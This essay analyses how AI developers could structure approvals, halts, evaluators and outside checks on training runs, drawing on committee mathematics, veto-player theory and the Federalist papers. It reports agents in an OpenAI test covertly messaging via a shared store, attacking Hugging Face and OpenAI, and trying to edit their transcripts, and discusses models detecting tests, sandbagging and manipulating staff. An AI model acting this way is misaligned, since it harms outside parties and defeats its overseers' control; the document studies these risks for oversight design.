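In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of organizing people who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower office and then a higher office accept it. In a polyarchy, either of two firms can accept it, so a project that one firm rejects can still be accepted by the other. Sah and Stiglitz had bureaucracies and markets in mind, but thought their approach also applied inside large companies.

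If n reviewers judge independently and each approves a project with probability p, the chance that it goes ahead is:

all must approve: p^n

any one may approve: 1 − (1 − p)^n

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees in which at least k of the n members must approve. The chance of approval is then the sum, for every j from k to n, of:

C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

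Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly j members approve.

Suppose five reviewers each approve a dangerous training run with probability 0.3 and a safe one with probability 0.8. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

| Approvals needed | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.2% | 33% |
| Four | 3% | 74% |
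| Three (a majority) | 16% | 94% |
| One | 83% | nearly 100% |

Unanimity blocks almost every dangerous run, but it also blocks two safe runs in three.

Now suppose a dangerous run is already under way, and each of the same five people wants to halt it with probability 0.7. If all five must agree, it stops only 17 percent of the time. If one is enough, it stops 99.8 percent of the time, but a safe run would also stop 67 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity for every important decision would therefore make a project very unlikely to start a dangerous run, but also unlikely to stop one already under way.

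Sah and Stiglitz noticed that an organization in which everyone must accept a project makes the same choices as one in which the project goes ahead unless somebody vetoes it, as long as communication takes no time or effort. In practice, a reviewer can withhold approval by doing nothing, but a veto has to reach everyone who is still working. This is a reason to give training runs permissions that expire, so that staff stop even if nobody has told them to.

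The rule should be stricter when the stakes are higher. By Sah and Stiglitz's method, if half of all proposed runs are dangerous and a dangerous run does about as much harm as a safe one does good, the five reviewers should decide by majority. They should require four approvals once the harm is more than about 1.5 times the good, and all five once it is more than about 14 times. If only one run in ten is dangerous, the harm has to be about 130 times the good before unanimity is best. Someone who thinks a dangerous run could kill everyone would still choose unanimity.

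More reviewers would reduce both kinds of mistake. Sah and Stiglitz point out in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if their judgements were better than random, and that only cost prevents this. Fifteen reviewers who needed nine approvals would pass 1.5 percent of dangerous runs and 98 percent of safe ones.

Reviewers may also be less strict when they know that others are checking. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each office in a hierarchy does best to screen less strictly than a firm in a polyarchy, because the other office checks the same project. If each of the five reviewers relaxed enough to approve half of all dangerous runs, unanimity would let through 3 percent of them instead of 0.2 percent.

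### When the reviewers share a mistake

These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose that half the time all five share one judgement, perhaps because they have read the same test results, and the other half they judge separately. Requiring unanimous approval then lets a dangerous run proceed about 15 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.002), more than 60 times as often as before and almost as often as a majority vote among five independent reviewers. Hiring another hundred reviewers would barely help, because whenever they all share a judgement they are no better than one person. Similarly, if one objection is enough to halt a run already under way, a dangerous run is stopped 85 percent of the time instead of 99.8 percent.

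AI poses an unusual problem for reviewers because the model under review may mislead all of them at once. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a report on how the US government might run such a project, cites evidence that models can tell when someone is testing them. A model might then hide its aims or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities. If it succeeds, it misleads everyone who relies on that test, however many approvals the project requires.

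Hastings-Woodhouse recommends an internal audit team that looks for ways the safety methods could fail, and a separate team that estimates the risk at each stage. These teams would make the reviewers much more independent if they ran their own tests than if both worked from the training team's results.

### One person acting alone

The case for requiring several approvals does not depend on bad motives. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, and the temperature drops. All 20 may want what is best for the world, but the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone, and the more countries there are, the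 more likely it is that one of them is badly mistaken.

In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If each of N agents has probability p of judging a harmful action worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula applies to five reviewers when any one of them can approve. If the action's harm equals the size of a typical error, four agents have about an even chance of including one who goes ahead.

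The curse applies equally when any one person can prevent something good, as when one member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution, so it counts against letting any single staff member halt a training run. If a project has 300 technical staff and each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly halting a particular safe run, someone will halt it 95 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share information, hold a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. If there are four agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds zero by at least the size of a typical error. An engineer who sees something worrying might likewise reason that 299 colleagues have seen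 it too and have not stopped the run. But her colleagues may not have looked, or may be reasoning the same way about her.

The historical record is mixed. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers presumably thought he should not. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that a principle favouring conformity would mostly slow progress. One commenter adds that a majority may amount to a single opinion if most of its members follow the same guru.

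When anyone can stop a project but nobody can proceed alone, one person's misjudgment can cause a halt but not a run. The project accepts the unilateralist's curse for halts in order to avoid it for runs, which makes sense if a mistaken halt does much less harm than a mistaken run. The case for this rule therefore depends heavily on how much harm halts do.

### What a veto protects

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he argues that adding veto players makes policy more stable, and that the effect is stronger the further apart their views are. For years every government in the European Union's Council of Ministers could block a law. In 1987 its members agreed to let large majorities decide many questions, and within five years the Union passed hundreds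 of laws and completed its single market.

Whether stability is good depends on the status quo. If a developer trains continuously unless its board votes to stop, any board member with a veto can keep training going. If training instead stops at set points until the board votes to continue, any of the same members can keep it paused. A project could therefore keep its board and change what happens when the board cannot agree.

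Tsebelis also shows that some veto players make no difference. Suppose a director would accept a 1 percent risk of disaster from a training run and the head of safety would accept 0.1 percent. Giving a veto to a third person who would accept 0.5 percent changes nothing, because the head of safety would already block any run that this person would block.

That seems to conflict with Sah and Stiglitz's model, in which another reviewer nearly always catches something. But their model assumes that everyone wants the same thing and may misjudge the facts, while Tsebelis's assumes that the players know what they are voting on and want different things. A director's loyal deputy could therefore catch her errors without restraining her abuses. To guard against both, a project needs reviewers with different loyalties as well as different evidence.

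Controlling the agenda is another source of power. A veto player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the outcome she likes best among those that the others will accept. If only the director can put proposals to the board, she could make the board choose between a training run with weak safeguards and no run at all, and never let it vote on the version it would prefer.

### A government project with a board

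Hastings-Woodhouse's design makes proceeding harder than stopping. A civilian-led board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to give its approval before a model's initial training, before its fine-tuning, before staff used it inside the project, and before it gained access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board voted in favor.

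Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. They would then have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour, and a credible threat would be reported to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt. Every order would pass through one designated contact, who would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

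That contact is a weak point. Hundreds of people would have the authority to stop a run, but the order could fail to get through if one person didn't pass it on. Adding a second contact would be a simple improvement.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal also leaves unclear what would happen if the board could not agree after a halt. She wants increasingly senior approval for longer pauses, which suggests that training restarts if nobody gives it. But she also wants a safety case and a supermajority before training resumes, which suggests that it stays stopped. With the five reviewers from the example, requiring three votes to extend the pause would keep a dangerous run stopped 84 percent of the time and a safe run 6 percent. Requiring four votes to restart would raise those figures to 97 and 26 percent.

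The board would, as far as possible, judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others. Hastings-Woodhouse hopes this will limit the board's power, and she treats the wider problem of power concentration as outside her report's scope. The design is therefore mainly a check on error, and a board that assesses only whether a model reliably follows instructions could approve one that obeys the wrong person.

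### An international project with kill switches

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* focuses more on abuse. It proposes that a coalition of countries hold a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence, at least for a short time. The monopoly would let the project pause for a few months at a time, and the coalition would keep any single country from turning the project into a dictatorship. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to the chip supply: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

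The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. These decisions would include when to deploy a model and what limits to place on its instructions, which should prevent it from being loyal to one country or person. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and all their leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

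Forethought expects a coalition to resist dictatorship better than one democracy would, because each member will fear the others and demand safeguards. It also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random.

Starting a training run is not one of the major decisions, so the United States could approve a dangerous run with its own votes unless the project's safety policy required more. The design therefore makes it hard to deploy a model but not necessarily to train one, even though Hastings-Woodhouse warns that some dangers could arise during training.

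The kill switches have the opposite problem. If any founder could stop the whole project, and each had a 5 percent chance of doing so needlessly in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown that year would be 37 percent. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, so a single nervous government could slow the project but not stop it.

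Forethought favours an international project only tentatively. It worries that such a project would be bureaucratic, make worse decisions, and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. It has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to prevent misalignment.

### The price of false alarms

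The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on how long the resulting pause lasts. In the earlier example of a developer with a six-month lead, each month of pause used up 1.2 months of the lead. Five mistaken pauses of a month each would use up the whole lead, while a hundred mistaken pauses of an hour each would use up about five days of it. This is a reason to let anyone call a short halt but require a group to extend it.

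Senior approval also limits sabotage by someone who fakes a safety concern. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a stricter alternative, in which staff could only request a halt and the audit or risk team would decide quickly. She notes that this might be too slow if a model could become uncontrollable within hours or minutes, a possibility she calls speculative but hard to rule out.

A safe model is more likely to be blocked if it needs repeated approvals. If four of the five reviewers had to approve it at each of four checkpoints, it would pass all of them only 30 percent of the time. That assumes each vote is independent and every refusal is final. A real team would improve its safety case and try again, but this takes time, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely.

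### Pressure to override a halt

The numbers also hold only if the reviewers vote as they think. If fear of a rival raised each reviewer's chance of approving a dangerous run from 0.3 to 0.6, requiring unanimous approval would let through 8 percent of such runs instead of 0.2 percent. The true figure would probably be higher than 8 percent, because the same fear would affect all five reviewers and their mistakes would no longer be independent.

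Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a centralized project would have an advantage here, because it could set one standard for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it. But she expects that fear of foreign rivals could still tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive. A large lead makes that temptation easier to resist.

People can also bypass a veto. Tsebelis describes how President Mitterrand of France refused to sign the ordinances of a right-wing government. The government's majority in parliament then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A director who could not get approval for a large training run might similarly divide it into smaller experiments that did not need approval. Tsebelis adds that if a political system cannot produce change, people may replace the government or the whole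 regime.

The rules for amendments therefore have to be at least as strict as the rules for dangerous steps. Forethought would make any amendment to the treaty a major decision. In Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the director could not abolish the board because its authority would come from Congress, but a president and Congress who both wanted to race could still abolish it.

### When stopping is the dangerous act

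Stopping a training run rarely hurts anyone directly, but stopping a model that people depend on might. If an AI system were managing a power grid, an engineer who switched it off because of a false alarm could cause a blackout. If it were defending hospitals against cyberattacks, attackers might strike while it was off. A dominant actor's models would probably be widely used, so this problem would grow with the actor's success.

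The approval formulas apply to any action, including a halt. If switching off the grid system is the dangerous step, letting any one of five people do it is the worst rule available. The project would do better to let anyone stop training or block new uses immediately, but require more people to agree before withdrawing a system from essential work. It could also keep human operators or an older model ready to take over, which would make more halts safe enough for one person to order.

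Hastings-Woodhouse comes close to this when she suggests simple majorities for reversible decisions and supermajorities for those that may be irreversible. Reversibility is often a better guide than whether an action sounds like stopping. If a founding government in Forethought's project switched off its chips, it could turn them on again the next week. Destroying them would permanently reduce what the coalition could do, including any safety research that needed those chips, so there is a good case for requiring a second government to agree.

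## The case for placing the checks outside

A dominant AI actor could let its director decide alone and rely on outsiders to find out what she did and punish her if she abused her power. Nobody inside could then block her decision to start a training run or to pause. Bank supervision works partly like this. The chief executive of a large bank can act quickly, but government examiners work in the building, and the authorities they report to can fine the bank or close it.

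Whether this deters abuse depends on how likely outsiders are to notice it and how much they can do about it. If p is the chance of discovery and S is what the leader then loses, the threat deters her when p × S exceeds what she expects to gain. A one-in-three chance of losing $3 billion should deter a leader who expects to gain $500 million, but not one who expects to gain control of a country.

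The threat of punishment is less effective against honest mistakes, because a director who believes a model is safe does not expect to be punished. The threat may make her check more carefully, but if she is still wrong, the outsiders have to find the mistake and persuade her before harm occurs.

### Six days at OpenAI

AI companies tried parts of this arrangement in 2026, after an attack in July. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software by a specified route. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

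METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to study how the agents had reasoned and cooperated. OpenAI planned for two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about how it built the datasets and noted gaps in them, so they spent six days there in all. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name.

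OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version, so METR paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

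The amount of material was probably a bigger problem than the redactions. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had used. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described how an attacker had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis, but was not confident it would have caught them.

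METR's investigators also admitted they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment, though it did accept free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. A bank examiner has less reason to worry about losing access, because the bank cannot refuse the next visit.

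The inquiry was small by METR's own standard. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

### From a pledge to contracts

On 12 September Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised his company would do the same. Neither promise settled who would choose the evaluators or what they could publish.

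Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations proposed terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant business with AI companies and to accept no payment that depends on what they find. Each company should take in several evaluator organizations and let them explain where they disagree. Evaluators should see what the company's senior risk staff see, talk to employees one to one, and be able to contact the board directly. They should also be able to publish their evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

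Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to an earlier Reuters report cited on 15 October in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic then became more open in its talks with METR.

The resulting agreement comes fairly close to the Forum's conditions. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto a finding, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports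 that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Anthropic's other evaluators have a narrower scope or less clear independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business, raises a question of independence because of its owner, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The Forum's rule against other significant business would probably exclude Accenture.

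OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Six of its staff will spend four months testing four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
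- Models have not attempted it while in use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

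METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which Mother Jones reported, that METR had proposed a broader scope. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and that Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work.

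Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio).

| Evaluator | Scope | Time | Staff and messages | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, July attack | Seven questions about 18 days | Six days on site | Staff answered questions | OpenAI, anything non-public |
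| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No end date reported | Access like a risk team's; staff encouraged to share | Anthropic, in narrow categories; METR can object publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert subversion by models | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves; no Slack | OpenAI, confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | One large training run, with a test of monitoring planned | Not reported | Interviews not specified; no Slack | OpenAI, confidential information |
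| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI approves; no Slack | OpenAI, confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; no Slack | OpenAI, confidential information |

### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

Most of the criticism concerned access to people. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

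OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. This answer is reasonable if the problem is an honest mistake, since the engineer who knows about it may be happy for her manager to know about the conversation. It is much weaker if the problem is the manager, because a request to speak to her would reveal to him who might be talking.

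Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he does not think they fulfil Altman's promise. The evaluators had little leverage to ask for more. Three of Transluce's leaders had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, and two months later their organization accepted access limited to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. If Transluce had refused, OpenAI could have chosen another evaluator.

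OpenAI has a legitimate reason to limit access. Each outsider with an employee's permissions gives spies another way to steal a model or a research secret, and a theft could shorten the lead that was supposed to make a pause possible. Attackers also target evaluators. In a list of its recent work, METR mentions two of its own security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

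### Knowing where to look

Outside reviewers have found problems that companies missed. METR describes two exercises, at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The reviewers found new vulnerabilities both times. However, the companies had told them which system to examine, and it is harder to find a problem when nobody has said where to look.

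Suppose the evidence of an abuse is in five records out of many thousands, and the evaluators have time to read 1 percent of the total. If they choose records at random, they have about a 5 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. If an employee tells them which tenth of the records to search, they have a 41 percent chance with the same amount of reading.

The July attack shows how much this can matter. At METR's request, OpenAI handed over a transcript from 26 June in which an agent had found other agents using the software store as a message board. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the store and approved new experiments on 7 July. The main message board appeared the next day. An evaluator who had seen the June transcript in time would have had good grounds to object to the restart, but tens of thousands of agents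 could be running at once, so somebody would have had to tell her which transcript to read. None of the 2026 agreements, as reported, lets an evaluator delay an experiment.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also depend on work done inside the company. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, answers to more than two dozen questions, and a draft of an internal review of the same report. METR (2026) published its original review alongside the updated one and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR could press for changes partly because someone inside Anthropic had already criticized the report in writing.

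Outside checks therefore replace only part of what internal checks do. Employees no longer need the power to block the director, but some of them still need to understand what is going on and be free to talk about it. This is compatible with coherence, because an engineer can stop work within an hour of the director's order and still describe the order to an evaluator that afternoon.

The arrangement becomes weaker if AI systems take over most of the engineering. Few employees may then understand the work, and evaluators would have to question AI systems that might be loyal to the director. The evaluators could also be short of staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up. Evaluators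 could use AI to read faster, as METR did in August, but they would need a model that the developer had not built.

### Opening all the research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and proposes total research transparency, under which developers would open all their research to outsiders. This would remove several weaknesses of the 2026 agreements. OpenAI would not be able to choose its critics or decide which training run they examined, and a worried employee could point to a document without asking permission to discuss it.

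Transparency on this scale suits the joint American and Chinese delay that the plan recommends better than it suits a single leader, whose rivals could read the research too. If they copied a method that had put the leader six months ahead, the leader could lose most of its time for a pause.

One criticism of the plan is that it lacks a decision procedure. Suppose a test result convinces half the experts that a model is hiding its aims, while the other half blame the test's design. Everyone has the same information, but someone still has to decide whether training continues. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* splits over evidence that all its members have seen.

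Another criticism is that people can explain evidence away. A developer could blame the July attack on the test and carry on, since ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to break by the intended route. That explanation would be partly true, because the impossible tasks did push agents to look for ways to cheat. But it would not explain why hundreds of agents attacked another company that they recognized was outside their task. When METR asked a second AI agent to re-examine the malicious code, the agent suggested that the first account might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the submission.

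A developer could reduce both problems by agreeing with outsiders, before a test, which results would stop the work. If any attack on an outside computer required a halt until independent investigators had found the cause, a clever explanation would not be enough to restart training. No list of triggers will cover every danger, though, so somebody would still have to judge the cases it missed.

### Who can punish a developer now

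The White House Accord of 29 September is the broadest commitment to outside review. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and agreed to independent evaluations, but it is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. It still gives critics something to hold the companies to, and OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors. But because the companies choose the evaluators and set the terms, they can meet the commitment with a narrow assessment.

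California took a more forceful approach when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro, he said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These are one side's allegations, but a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and make executives answer questions under oath, which no evaluator can do by contract. Courts are slow, though. California sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could easily take longer than any AI company's lead in 2026 would last.

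Legally required audits, such as those Illinois has introduced, are harder for a company to cancel when the results become embarrassing. The European Union has gone further by attaching penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

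For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $3 billion. If the company had an even chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $1.5 billion. That is a serious deterrent to cutting corners on documentation, but a small price for a lasting lead over every competitor. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts purely military systems. A company that kept its best model for its own research, or a government that built one for its army, could avoid much of the Act.

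### A leader too strong to punish

Sanctions work when the leader needs something that other people can take away, such as customers, chips, electricity or legal permission to operate. A dominant AI developer would need some of these less than today's companies do. Its customers would have no other supplier, and regulators might hesitate to withdraw a system that ran hospitals and power grids. If the government relied on the company's models for defence, it might be unwilling to prosecute the director.

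With only one leading developer, outsiders would also find it harder to argue for better access, because they would have no better offer to point to. By contrast, critics could judge OpenAI's terms in November against what Anthropic had offered a month earlier.

The difficulty of imposing outside checks depends on the kind of actor. A home government can punish a company as long as government officials are independent of the company. With a national project, the president could control both the project and the prosecutors, so pressure would have to come from courts, the legislature or foreign suppliers. The members of a consortium could at least put pressure on one another.

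Outside evaluators would need more access than any company granted in 2026 to be a real substitute for insiders who can say no. They would have to choose whom to interview, hold the interviews in private, read internal messages, and decide for themselves which models and training runs to examine. The law would have to protect employees who approached them. A copy of the important records should go straight to storage that neither the developer nor its AI systems can alter, because some agents in the July attack tried to work out how to edit or delete their own transcripts. If the company and the evaluators disagreed about a redaction, a third party with security clearance could settle it. The evaluators should also report to an authority that can act on their findings, since publication alone puts little pressure on a leader who no longer needs public approval.

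That authority would need a sanction that takes effect quickly and that a rich leading developer cannot just pay for. One possibility is a permit for large training runs that expires every 60 days, with hardware in the data centres that stops the runs if the permit lapses. Evaluators who found a danger, or who could not see enough to rule one out, would advise the authority not to renew it. This would move the power to approve the next step outside the project, but the director could still halt everything on her own.

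The permit authority might also wrongly refuse a safe run, or a president might fill it with allies and use it to take over the project. Dividing control of the hardware among several governments would make a takeover harder but cause more needless refusals, as with Forethought's kill switches. The authority would also need a separate, faster procedure for training a safer replacement model during a pause.

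It would be far easier to have outsiders install the switch before a developer becomes dominant. AI companies in 2026 have leads of weeks, constantly need new chips, and face regulators who can still hurt them. A developer two years ahead would have much less reason to agree.

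## Whether dividing power costs the capacity to act

If the permit authority were outside the project, the director could still decide alone within it. The US Constitution of 1787 similarly put one person in charge of carrying out the laws and gave most of the power to restrain him to other institutions.

### One president to act and to blame

Alexander Hamilton argued for a single president in *Federalist 70*, one of the newspaper essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. He wanted "energy" in the executive, the branch that carries out laws and commands the army. He reasoned that a feeble executive carries out the laws badly, and that this amounts to bad government.

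Hamilton listed four ingredients of energy in an executive: unity, duration, adequate support and competent powers. Unity means one person holds the office, and duration means he holds it long enough to finish what he starts. Support is mainly a salary that the legislature cannot cut to control him, and the powers include the veto and command of the armed forces. The head of an AI project could have unity and still have little energy, for example if her board could dismiss her at any monthly meeting or if another executive controlled the chips.

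Hamilton expected one person to act faster and keep secrets better than a group. Two leaders of equal rank may disagree and attract rival followings, and people often oppose a plan simply because they had no part in making it. He accepted such disagreement in a legislature, where slower decisions are often better and opposition should end once a decision is made. But disagreement within the executive can hamper a measure the whole time it is being carried out. By this reasoning, a board could usefully spend a week arguing about whether a danger justifies a halt, but there is no benefit in continuing the argument in the data centres after the order has gone out.

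Hamilton also thought a single leader was safer. In *Federalist 70*, he argued that a republic's safety depends on its leaders being dependent on the people and responsible to them. He thought a council weakens that responsibility because its members can blame one another, leaving the public unable to tell whom to punish. Similarly, an AI director whose safety committee approves every training run could blame the committee after an accident.

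This is a good argument against committees that vote in secret, but a weaker one against reviewers who each sign a written decision with reasons. Blame also has to have consequences. A president faces elections and impeachment, while the head of a dominant developer might face neither. And after an irreversible catastrophe, it is little use knowing who was at fault.

Hamilton did not think a small group was much protection against abuse either. A few people can unite behind a clever leader and have more influence together than any of them would alone. Forethought's hope that a coalition would resist dictatorship therefore depends on the coalition's members staying suspicious of one another.

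### Madison on means and motives

Madison was more worried about power collecting in one place. In *Federalist 47* he called the accumulation of legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands the very definition of tyranny, even if voters had chosen the people who held it. He thought each branch could have some part in the others' work, but saw danger when whoever held all of one power also held all of another. The head of an AI developer might combine powers in this way on a small scale if she wrote the rules for its models' behavior, directed the training, and judged whether a model had broken the rules.

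*Federalist 48* explains why written limits, which Madison called "parchment barriers", are not enough. Several American states had declared in their constitutions that the branches must be separate, but their legislatures had taken over the other branches' work.

Madison's remedy, in *Federalist 51*, was to give the people in each branch the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive to use them. A safety officer who can veto a training run has the means, but she has little motive if the director sets her pay and chooses her next job. The head of a competing research team may have plenty of motive to object but no power to do so. Madison wanted officials in each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay, and he accepted permanent tenure for judges so that they would soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

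The two men's essays describe the same design. The president alone commands the army, but Congress funds it, and the Constitution limits each appropriation to two years. Congress can also remove a president, and courts can rule against him. Neither has to agree before the president orders troops to stop shooting. The government keeps much of its speed because the other branches control its money and rules but leave individual orders to the president.

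A legislature could treat a national AI project the same way, by paying for computing power in short instalments. The director could halt training on any day but could continue it only while the money lasted. A company that funded its training from its own sales would not need anyone to approve the next instalment.

Borrowing this design for a dominant AI actor raises a difficulty. Madison thought the legislature was the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two houses and strengthen the executive against it. In an AI project, the strongest office would probably be the director's, so Madison's reasoning would favour dividing that office or greatly strengthening the people around it.

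### Law, politics and the bureaucracy

In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that Madison's design now does little to restrain a modern president in a crisis, because Congress and the courts know too little and move too slowly. Congress quickly gave the executive broad powers after the attacks of September 2001 and again in the financial crisis of 2008. Posner and Vermeule think politics still restrains presidents, more than law does, because presidents need public support and have to worry about elections. A president whom people distrust may limit himself, perhaps by appointing members of the other party, to show that his motives are good.

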